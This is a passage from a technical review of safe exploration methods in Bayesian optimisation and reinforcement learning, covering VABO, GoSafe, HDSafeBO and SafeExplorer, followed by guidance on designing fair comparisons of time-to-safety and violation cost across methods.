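VABO picks the setting with the highest constrained expected improvement, but only among settings that satisfy

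$$\Pr\big(\text{violation cost of the trial}\le \beta_t B_t\big)\ge 1-\epsilon_t.$$

Here $B_t$ is the budget remaining before trial $t$, $\beta_t$ is the share of it that the trial may use, and $\epsilon_t$ is the accepted chance that the trial uses more. To stay within the budget over 20 trials with 95% probability, each trial may have at most a 0.26% chance of using more than its share.

With these numbers and $\beta_t=1$, VABO would test setting X from the cooling example only if the remaining budget were at least 7.8, because X could plausibly exceed the limit by 2.8 degrees. Otherwise, it would test Y. With a budget of zero, VABO tests only settings that the model predicts are safe with high probability, which resembles safe optimisation. With an infinite budget, every setting is allowed and VABO becomes ordinary constrained optimisation.

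Xu and colleagues tested VABO on a detailed simulation of a vapour compression system, the type of machine used in air conditioners. The optimiser adjusted an expansion valve and the speeds of two fans to save power while keeping the refrigerant leaving the compressor at or below 331 kelvin. The results after 20 steps were as follows:

- With a budget of 0, VABO found better settings sooner than a safe method based on SafeOpt.
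- With a budget of 10, it reduced power by about 9% compared with the best of the initial safe settings. It improved much faster than the safe method and slightly faster than constrained optimisation, and it stayed well within its budget.
- Raising the budget to 20 brought little further benefit.
- Constrained optimisation, which has no budget, ran up a violation cost more than ten times as large as 10.

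The constrained method caused most of its violations after step 12, when it made large changes to the valve while keeping the indoor fan slow. A single violation of 10 degrees would have used up ten times the budget. In this case, ignoring the size of violations made the search more harmful without making it faster.

The result for a budget of 0 fits the axis-drive study. Xu and colleagues suggest that the safe method spent many trials enlarging its safe region, while VABO enlarged it only where better settings might lie. Exploring the edge of the safe region can therefore waste trials even when it does no harm. But VABO's probability of staying within budget also depends on the Gaussian process being accurate, so a length scale that is too long can make it exceed the budget.

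### Reaching a separate safe region

SafeOpt can't cross a region of unsafe settings. If weak gains are safe, medium gains cause a fall and strong gains are safe again, a search that starts with weak gains never reaches the strong ones. Baumann, Marco and colleagues (2021), in *GoSafe*, get round this by watching the machine during each trial and stepping in before it fails. The method has three stages:

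1. It runs SafeOpt among the settings connected to the starting one.
2. It starts the machine from different positions and speeds to learn from which of them a known safe setting can still recover.
3. It tries settings anywhere in the range. If the machine reaches the edge of the region from which it can recover, a safe backup setting takes over.

Like SOOPER, GoSafe switches to a known policy in the middle of an episode, but it learns directly which starting states are safe instead of learning a model of how the machine moves. If it finds a new safe region in the third stage, it returns to the first stage to explore that region.

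GoSafe's proof of safety relies on assumptions similar to SafeOpt's and also requires continuous monitoring. GoSafe is guaranteed to find the best overall setting only if that setting keeps the machine within the region of states GoSafe can learn to recover from. A setting that swings the machine far out before stabilising it would trigger the backup every time, even if the setting never caused a failure.

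Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a real Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm that has to balance an upright pole. The optimiser adjusted two gains, and a trial failed if the arm or the pole moved 90 degrees from its central position. The first stage took 20 trials and the second took 100. In the third stage, the backup ended most trials early, but GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, where the best gains earned a slightly higher reward than those in the first. The pole did not fall in any run.

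Constrained optimisation found gains of similar quality in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. GoSafe had used 120 trials before its global search began, so it needed at least 92 to 102 more trials than constrained optimisation to avoid 7 to 10 failures, or about 9 to 15 extra trials per failure avoided. Constrained optimisation is quicker if resetting the pendulum after a fall takes no longer than a few ordinary trials. If a fall damages the arm, avoiding it may be worth even several hundred trials.

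The comparison isn't entirely like for like, because Baumann and colleagues gave the constrained method a length scale ten times as long for the gains so that it would explore faster. A shorter length scale might have led to fewer failures but more trials. They also based the comparison on two runs of the constrained method.

### More settings and newer applications

All these experiments adjusted two or three numbers. Safe methods struggle with more because each trial certifies only a small neighbourhood. In the earlier example, one measurement certified all settings within about 0.32 length scales. With two gains, that region covers about a third of a square one length scale wide. With ten gains, it covers about 0.003% of the corresponding ten-dimensional cube.

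*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeOpt could not expand its safe region on a synthetic task with 1,000 settings. The paper's method, HDSafeBO, compresses the settings into fewer dimensions and searches near the best safe result so far. It accepts some unsafe trials to speed up the search. On the synthetic task, 81% of its samples were safe, compared with 77% or 78% for the other methods.

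Wei and colleagues also used HDSafeBO to adjust electrodes implanted in the spinal cord of a paraplegic patient. They began with 132 configurations based on clinical knowledge and ran 504 further trials over a month. The selectivity of the stimulation improved for seven of eight muscles. Three of the new trials (0.6%) were rated unsafe because they caused large leg movements, but no pain or physical damage. On the synthetic task, 19% of samples were unsafe. Clinical knowledge had already restricted the range of configurations, so the low rate can't be credited to the algorithm alone. No other method was tested for comparison.

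Unstable trials still occur in recent work on real vehicles. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) tuned four gains that keep a vehicle on its path. Manual tuning had taken about 40 real trials to find consistently stable gains. The optimiser's data included several unstable trials, which it used to identify gains to avoid. Constrained optimisation typically uses unstable trials this way, and the approach suits a vehicle that can stop safely when it becomes unstable.

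An engineer can also limit the harm from each failure instead of the number of failures. *Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) does this for robot joints by checking mathematically whether proposed gains should be stable, then monitoring each trial and stopping it quickly if the motion starts to diverge. A failure count would miss the benefit of stopping early, because a trial stopped after a tenth of a second counts the same as one that shakes the joint for ten seconds.

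In aircraft manufacturing, one bad trial could damage an expensive part. In *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) choose the forces that bend one fuselage section to fit the next. They point out that an earlier constrained method favoured forces likely to be safe but did not guarantee that every combination it tested was safe. Their method tests only combinations that it predicts, with high confidence, will not damage the material.

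They also use quantum computing to reduce the number of samples needed to average out noise. Halving the error normally takes four times as many samples, but only twice as many with their technique. The quantum computer has to query a model of the assembly, so the technique reduces computation but not the number of times actuators push on a real fuselage.

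## How to design a fair comparison

A researcher who wants to compare methods fairly on both time and harm must make several choices before training begins. Any one of them can change which method performs best.

### What each method knows at the start

Some methods start with a safe policy, a simulator or a set of demonstrations, and others start with none of these. Liaw and Plaut left related algorithms out of their simulations because the assumptions differed too much to compare them fairly. Omitting them is better than comparing them unfairly, but it leaves readers with no comparison. The alternatives are to give every method the same starting knowledge, as Wendl and colleagues did with their baseline policy, or to add the harm done in acquiring each method's starting knowledge to that method's total.

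*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a comparison can change when it counts failures from training the safety component. The method trains simulated legged robots with PPO, but a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the robot strays too far from standing upright. During training, plain PPO had 255 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on HalfCheetah (a runner that moves in a plane), 43 times as many on the four-legged Ant and 21 times as many on a model of the Unitree Go1, a commercial four-legged robot. These figures leave out the falls that happened while the recovery policy was learning. When all of those falls were counted against a single training run, the ratios dropped to 21.3, 2.0 and 2.8.

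The table gives average falls per run over ten seeds. The column with pretraining is calculated from those ratios. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had no recovery policy, so they have no pretraining to count.

| Robot | PPO | SafeExplorer | SafeExplorer with pretraining | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | about 180 | 17 | 9 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | about 19,000 | 838 | 3,586 |
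| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | about 6,200 | 37,364 | 12,859 |

SafeExplorer falls about as often as CPO on HalfCheetah and Ant without the charge, but with it, SafeExplorer falls more than ten times as often on HalfCheetah and more than twenty times as often on Ant. It still has the fewest falls on Go1, and it earns more reward than both constrained methods on all three robots.

The right total depends on where the recovery policy learns, since falls in a simulator use only computing time. A recovery policy can also serve several training runs, so the falls from training it can be divided among them. With ten runs on Ant, SafeExplorer would have about 2,700 falls per run, including each run's share, or 14 times fewer than PPO.

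The same question applies to recorded data. A method that learns only from recordings causes no further falls, but making the recordings may have caused some. That harm counts if a company ran its robots specifically to collect training data, but not if it recorded them in normal operation, because using those recordings adds no harm. It is safest to report the total both with and without the harm from recording. For a method that learns from a mentor, the quantity to count is the number of times the learner asked for help.

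A fair test also includes both the best available starting knowledge and weaker versions, because its quality affects the results. On another simulated robot, Walker2D, Daneshmand and colleagues found that poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO. For a method with an exploration guarantee, the test needs at least one baseline policy with a small initial margin $d$, which DOPE's main comparison did not include.

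### One definition of safe

Every method should get the same safety limit, because a learner tries to meet the limit it is given. Daneshmand and colleagues gave CPO and PPO-Lagrangian a limit of 0.05 falls per episode, while SafeExplorer tries to make falls as rare as possible. Training on Ant lasted 8 million steps, or 8,000 full episodes, so a constrained learner could have fallen about 400 times without exceeding its limit. The lenient limit doesn't explain these results, since CPO exceeded it, falling 838 times on Ant and settling at 0.96 falls per episode on Go1, but it could decide the ranking when methods perform similarly.

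A study should score methods by the definition of safety they were trained on. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts an episode as safe only if every state in it satisfies every constraint. A method that keeps the expected total cost below $b$ may score badly by this definition even when it works as intended. If a method can't train on the stricter definition, a study can score all the methods by both definitions.

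A study also has to state whether its time is $T_{\text{run}}$, $T_{\text{id}}$ or $T_{\text{keep}}$, and use the same one for every method.

### Tests that a policy can pass by luck

The training record shows how much harm a learner did, but checking whether its current policy is safe requires separate test episodes without exploration. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) measure both in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*. They take the cost rate and the longest runs of unsafe steps from training, then test the final policy for 100 episodes and report its average cost across all episodes and in the worst half. They also measure runs of unsafe steps separately for each third of training, so that later episodes can't dilute the early ones. On a real machine, test episodes take time and can do harm, so they should count toward both the time to a first safe policy and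 the total cost of exploration.

The test should use the policy that people will deploy. With the recovery policy switched off, SafeExplorer's final policy on Ant fell about 90 times in testing, compared with 939 for PPO. On Go1, the reward was lower without the recovery policy, so an owner would need to keep it running.

Test results are estimates, and a policy can pass by luck. Suppose that $b=25$ and a policy has a true cost of 30, so it is unsafe. A researcher estimates its cost from a batch of test episodes with a standard error of 5. The estimate comes out below 25 if it is more than one standard error too low, which happens 16% of the time. If the policy doesn't change and the researcher tests it ten times independently, the chance of at least one pass is

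$$1-(1-0.159)^{10}\approx 0.82.$$

A researcher who records the first passed test as the time to a first safe policy will probably report a time even for a learner that never had a safe policy. This error favours methods that are tested more often, because they have more chances to pass, and unsafe methods whose costs vary more, because they are more likely to pass by chance. All methods should have the same test schedule.

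Stricter rules reduce these false crossings. The next table shows four rules applied to the same policy. It assumes that episode costs have a standard deviation of 50, so a standard error of 5 requires 100 test episodes.

| Rule for declaring the policy safe | Episodes per test | Chance of a false crossing within ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| One estimate below 25 | 100 | 82% |
| One estimate below 25 | 400 | 21% |
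| Two estimates in a row below 25 | 100 | 18% |
| One estimate below 12.1 | 100 | 0.2% |

The last rule requires the estimate to be at least 2.58 standard errors below the threshold. A policy exactly at the threshold would have at most a 5% chance of passing at least one of the ten tests. However, a policy with a true cost of 20, which is safe, would pass a single test only 6% of the time. With too few test episodes, the rule therefore tends to make the measured time to a first safe policy too late instead of too early. With 1,600 episodes per test, the cut-off rises to 21.8 and the safe policy passes 92% of the time.

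Tomilin and colleagues averaged each final policy's cost over 128 test episodes and counted a method as safe on a task if its measured cost was below 25. By that rule, P3O was safe on five of the eight easiest CRAX tasks. On one of the other three, its cost was 25.2, which would have passed with a tolerance of 0.5.

A method that passes the safety check several times can still become unsafe later. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), the method IPO did well in the middle of training but eventually failed to stay on safe trajectories. Daneshmand and colleagues count a robot as successful only once its average recent reward reaches a set level and stays there for a whole window of training. The same rule would work for cost, with the average staying below $b$ for the whole window.

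Choosing the best saved policy creates a similar bias. If ten saved policies all have a true cost of 30 and the standard error is 5, the lowest of the ten estimates averages about 22. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by using ten episodes to pick a policy from each training run and a separate 1,000 to evaluate it. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* (2025) avoids selection by always reporting the policy after 200,000 steps. But it discloses that the researchers tuned the methods on the same test episodes, so the results may still be too favourable. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) uses separate random seeds for its driving tests, but the scenarios still come from the training pool, so good results don't show that a policy is safe on unfamiliar roads.

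### How many clean episodes are enough

For some machines, the limit is on the chance that an episode fails, for example by ending in a crash. To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails in less than 5% of episodes takes 59 test episodes without a failure. A policy that failed 5% of the time would get through 59 episodes with probability

$$0.95^{59}\approx 0.0485,$$

while 58 episodes would leave a probability just above 0.05. For small failure rates, the number needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate. Showing that a policy fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 clean episodes, and less than 0.1% takes 2,995.

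Good policies often fail this test. One that crashes in 2% of episodes is well within the 5% limit but has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 episodes without a crash. A researcher can decide in advance to allow one failure, which raises the number of episodes to 93. Adding episodes only after seeing a failure would break the 95% guarantee, because it gives an unsafe policy a second chance to pass.

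The 59 episodes must all come from one policy. If a researcher tests ten trained policies for six episodes each, a policy that fails 5% of the time has a 74% chance of completing all six of its episodes without a failure.

### A common horizon

Every method should train for the same length of time, and the total harm should be counted over the whole run. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) trains every method for 500,000 steps with ten seeds and keeps a running total of violations.

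The choice of time unit can favour one method. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a learner that spends 9,999 steps mapping a maze in its first episode and takes a nearly perfect route in its second. Another learner reaches the goal by chance after 100 steps in its first episode and still has much to learn. If time is counted in episodes, the first learner seems to learn much faster, but it has had about a hundred times as much experience. Patterson and colleagues therefore measure time in steps.

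Failures that end an episode make the difference larger. On Ant, PPO fell once every 213 steps on average, so its 8 million steps included at least 37,600 episodes. A learner that never fell would have completed only 8,000. If both had the same number of episodes instead of steps, the learner that never fell would get more than four times as much experience. Episodes may still be the better unit if resetting the machine takes longer than running it, and a study can easily report both.

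Algorithms trained for the same number of steps can take different amounts of computing time. Tomilin and colleagues ran 500 million steps each of PPO and SAC, an algorithm that stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. PPO took 13 minutes and SAC took 41. On a physical machine, this difference would usually matter less than the number of steps.

### Runs that never become safe

If all runs stop at the same horizon, evaluators have to decide how to count those that haven't found a safe policy by then. Suppose method A finds a safe policy at episode 100 in 6 of 10 runs but finds none within 1,000 episodes in the other 4, while method B finds one at episode 300 in all 10.

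| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time, successful runs only | 100 | 300 |
| Median time, all runs | 100 | 300 |
| Mean time, capped at 1,000 | 460 | 300 |
| Runs that became safe | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Leaving out the unsuccessful runs makes A look three times as fast as B. Counting each of them as 1,000 episodes makes B look faster, but that result depends on the horizon. The two methods would tie at a horizon of 600 episodes, and A would look faster at 500, with a capped mean of 260.

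No single average is right, so a study should show the share of runs that have become safe by each point in training. A's share jumps to 60% at episode 100 and stays there, while B's stays at zero until episode 300 and then jumps to 100%. Daneshmand and colleagues report the number of successful runs next to each average and add a lower bound that includes the unsuccessful ones. On Ant, SafeExplorer reached the main reward level in all ten runs, but PPO, CPO and the other rival methods never reached it, so an average for them would be meaningless.

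Which method is better also depends on whether the owner can start again. If A isn't safe after 100 episodes, the owner could restart it from scratch with a new seed. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, so A would need $100/0.6\approx167$ episodes on average, well below B's 300. This works only if attempts are independent, the owner can reliably recognise a safe policy, and a failed attempt doesn't break the machine.

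Ten runs per method is also a small sample for judging reliability. If the two methods were equally reliable, all four failures would still occur in the same method's runs about 9% of the time. B had no failures in its ten runs, but this shows with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below 26%.

### Equal tuning effort

Methods can have the same settings without being equally tuned. Tomilin and colleagues tested different values of the entropy coefficient, which sets how much a policy is rewarded for varying its actions. The table shows the reward on Point Push after 300 million steps, averaged over three seeds. Costs were between 24 and 26 in every case.

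| Entropy coefficient | PPOLag | PPOPID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

FOCOPS ranks first of the four methods with the lower value and last with the higher one. A researcher who picks one value for all the methods therefore also determines which method ranks first, perhaps without knowing it.

Patterson and colleagues recommend tuning in two stages. In the first, the researcher tries a range of settings for each method, with several runs per setting, and extends the range if the best value lies at its edge. In the second, the researcher reruns the chosen settings with new seeds, because they may have scored best in the first stage partly by luck. Every method should also get the same number of tuning runs.

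All methods should also be tuned for the same goal. SafeExplorer has a setting for how strongly the learner imitates successful recoveries. On HalfCheetah, a value of 0.01 gave the highest reward but 142 falls, while 0.001 gave only 33 falls. Daneshmand and colleagues chose 0.001 to limit falls. If they had tuned a rival method for reward, comparing the two on falls would have been unfair to the rival.

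Tuning a method on a real machine does harm too. Trying 12 settings with three runs each takes 36 runs, and if each has a cumulative violation of 1,000, the total is 36,000 before the reported experiment begins. A method that works well at its default settings avoids this harm. A study should therefore report the number of tuning runs and the harm they did, or at least include results for the default settings.

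### Thresholds that bind

A cost limit has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. Researchers can check this by first training a method that ignores cost, such as plain PPO in CRAX. The two CRAX tasks where the limit didn't bind at the easiest level become useful for comparing methods at higher levels. On Humanoid Height, the limit binds at the middle level, where PPO's cost rises to 52.1. On Walker Pathway, it binds only at the hardest level, where PPO's cost is 36.7.

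The other way to make a limit bind is to lower it. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag with thresholds of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward much more than relaxing it to 35 increased it. Two methods with similar rewards at 35 could therefore have very different rewards at 15, which a study that tests only one threshold would miss. The lowest threshold must still be achievable, or every method's time to a first safe policy would be infinite.

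### How many seeds

Results differ between repetitions because the starting network and the learner's experience both depend on chance. Tomilin and colleagues measured how many seeds it takes to average this out. They trained all eight of their methods with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost. The half-width of the interval, as a share of the mean, fell as follows:

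| Seeds | Average half-width |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Additional seeds brought smaller gains, and the hardest tasks still had interval half-widths of about 30% with 20 seeds. Using few seeds can also make results look more certain than they are. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. Eckel and colleagues used three seeds, so their intervals could also be misleadingly narrow.

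Average reward can vary widely between batches of seeds. On HalfCheetah, a variant of SafeExplorer averaged 3,870 in a batch of five seeds and 2,608 in a batch of ten. In the first batch alone, the component that distinguished this variant appeared to nearly double the reward.

Measuring harm may take more seeds than measuring reward. SafeExplorer's reward on Ant was 2,698 with a standard deviation of 237 between seeds, which gives a 95% interval of about ±6% with ten seeds. Its falls averaged 866 with a standard deviation of 718, which gives an interval of about ±59%. Narrowing that to ±20% would take nearly 70 seeds. The CRAX figures come from final scores, but five or ten seeds may also be far too few for measuring harm during training.

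Running more test episodes doesn't make up for training with too few seeds. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses 10,000 test episodes per method, which come from ten trained policies. If 90% of such episodes were safe, every policy might fail in 10% of its episodes, or one policy might fail in all of its episodes and the other nine in none. The paper reports the safety rate of the worst seed, which distinguishes these cases. *Learning Multi-Timescale Interventions under Safety and Resource Constraints* treats each training seed as one observation, however many episodes it includes.

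Researchers should also keep their bad runs, because in a safety study an outlier may be the run that would have destroyed the machine. Patterson and colleagues note that scientists who test rats in mazes often exclude poor performers, partly because they know of genes that cause poor performance on particular tasks. Nobody has comparable knowledge about learning algorithms, so Patterson and colleagues advise caution in dropping outliers.

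### Plotting time against cost

The results can be plotted with one point per run, with the time to a first safe policy on the horizontal axis and the cumulative violation up to the common horizon on the vertical axis. Runs that never became safe go at the right-hand edge with a hollow marker. Each method has its own colour and each of its settings its own shape, so that readers can see whether changing a setting reduces one measure but increases the other. A second plot can show total exploration cost. For methods that start with a safe policy, the horizontal axis can instead be the time to a safe policy that also earns a set reward.

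Suppose that method A exceeds the limit by 10 in every unsafe episode and method B by 5. Their 20 runs would appear at three places:

| Runs | Time to a first safe policy | Cumulative violation after 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| A, 6 runs | 100 | 1,000 |
| A, 4 runs | More than 1,000 | 10,000 |
| B, 10 runs | 300 | 1,500 |

A is better than B on both measures in six of its ten runs, but its averages are worse, with a capped time of 460 and a violation of 4,600. Readers can also see that restarting A after each failed attempt of 100 episodes would give an average violation of about 1,667, slightly more than B's, in a little over half B's time.

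The required reward can also affect the ranking. Daneshmand and colleagues plotted falls before success for seven reward levels on each robot. At the lowest level on HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian succeeded in all ten runs with about one fall, while SafeExplorer succeeded in nine with about eight falls. At levels of 2,850 and above, no method both succeeded more often than SafeExplorer and had fewer falls. A researcher who reported only one level could have picked either result.

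*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) says that one algorithm dominates another if it has a higher reward and a lower cost. The same idea applies to time and violation. If one method is better on both in every setting, there is no need to combine them. If neither dominates, a single score needs a price for harm:

$$\text{score}=T+wV,$$

where $T$ is the time in episodes, $V$ is the cumulative violation and $w$ is the number of episodes of delay that are as bad as one unit of violation. The bold learner in the first section was safe after 20 episodes with a violation of 1,100, and the slower one after 60 episodes with a violation of 900. Their scores are equal when

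$$20+1{,}100w=60+900w,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=0.2.$$

If an episode on a test track costs €200, the two learners cost the same when each unit of violation causes €40 of wear. The bold learner is cheaper at €30 per unit (€37,000 compared with €39,000), and the slower one is cheaper at €50 (€57,000 compared with €59,000).

A weighted score is justified when the price comes from outside the experiment, such as a repair bill, and the researcher fixes it before seeing the results. The damage must also grow in proportion to the violation. If one large violation can wreck the machine while a hundred small ones do nothing, no value of $w$ is right. When different owners have different prices, the break-even value is more useful than a score because each owner can compare it with their own price.

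*Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead divides reward by cost when neither algorithm dominates. This avoids having to decide how much reward a unit of cost is worth, but it can favor a policy that does very little. A policy with a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 has a ratio of 10, while one with a reward of 80 and a cost of 20 has a ratio of 4. Both are safe under a cost threshold of 25, and most owners would want the second.
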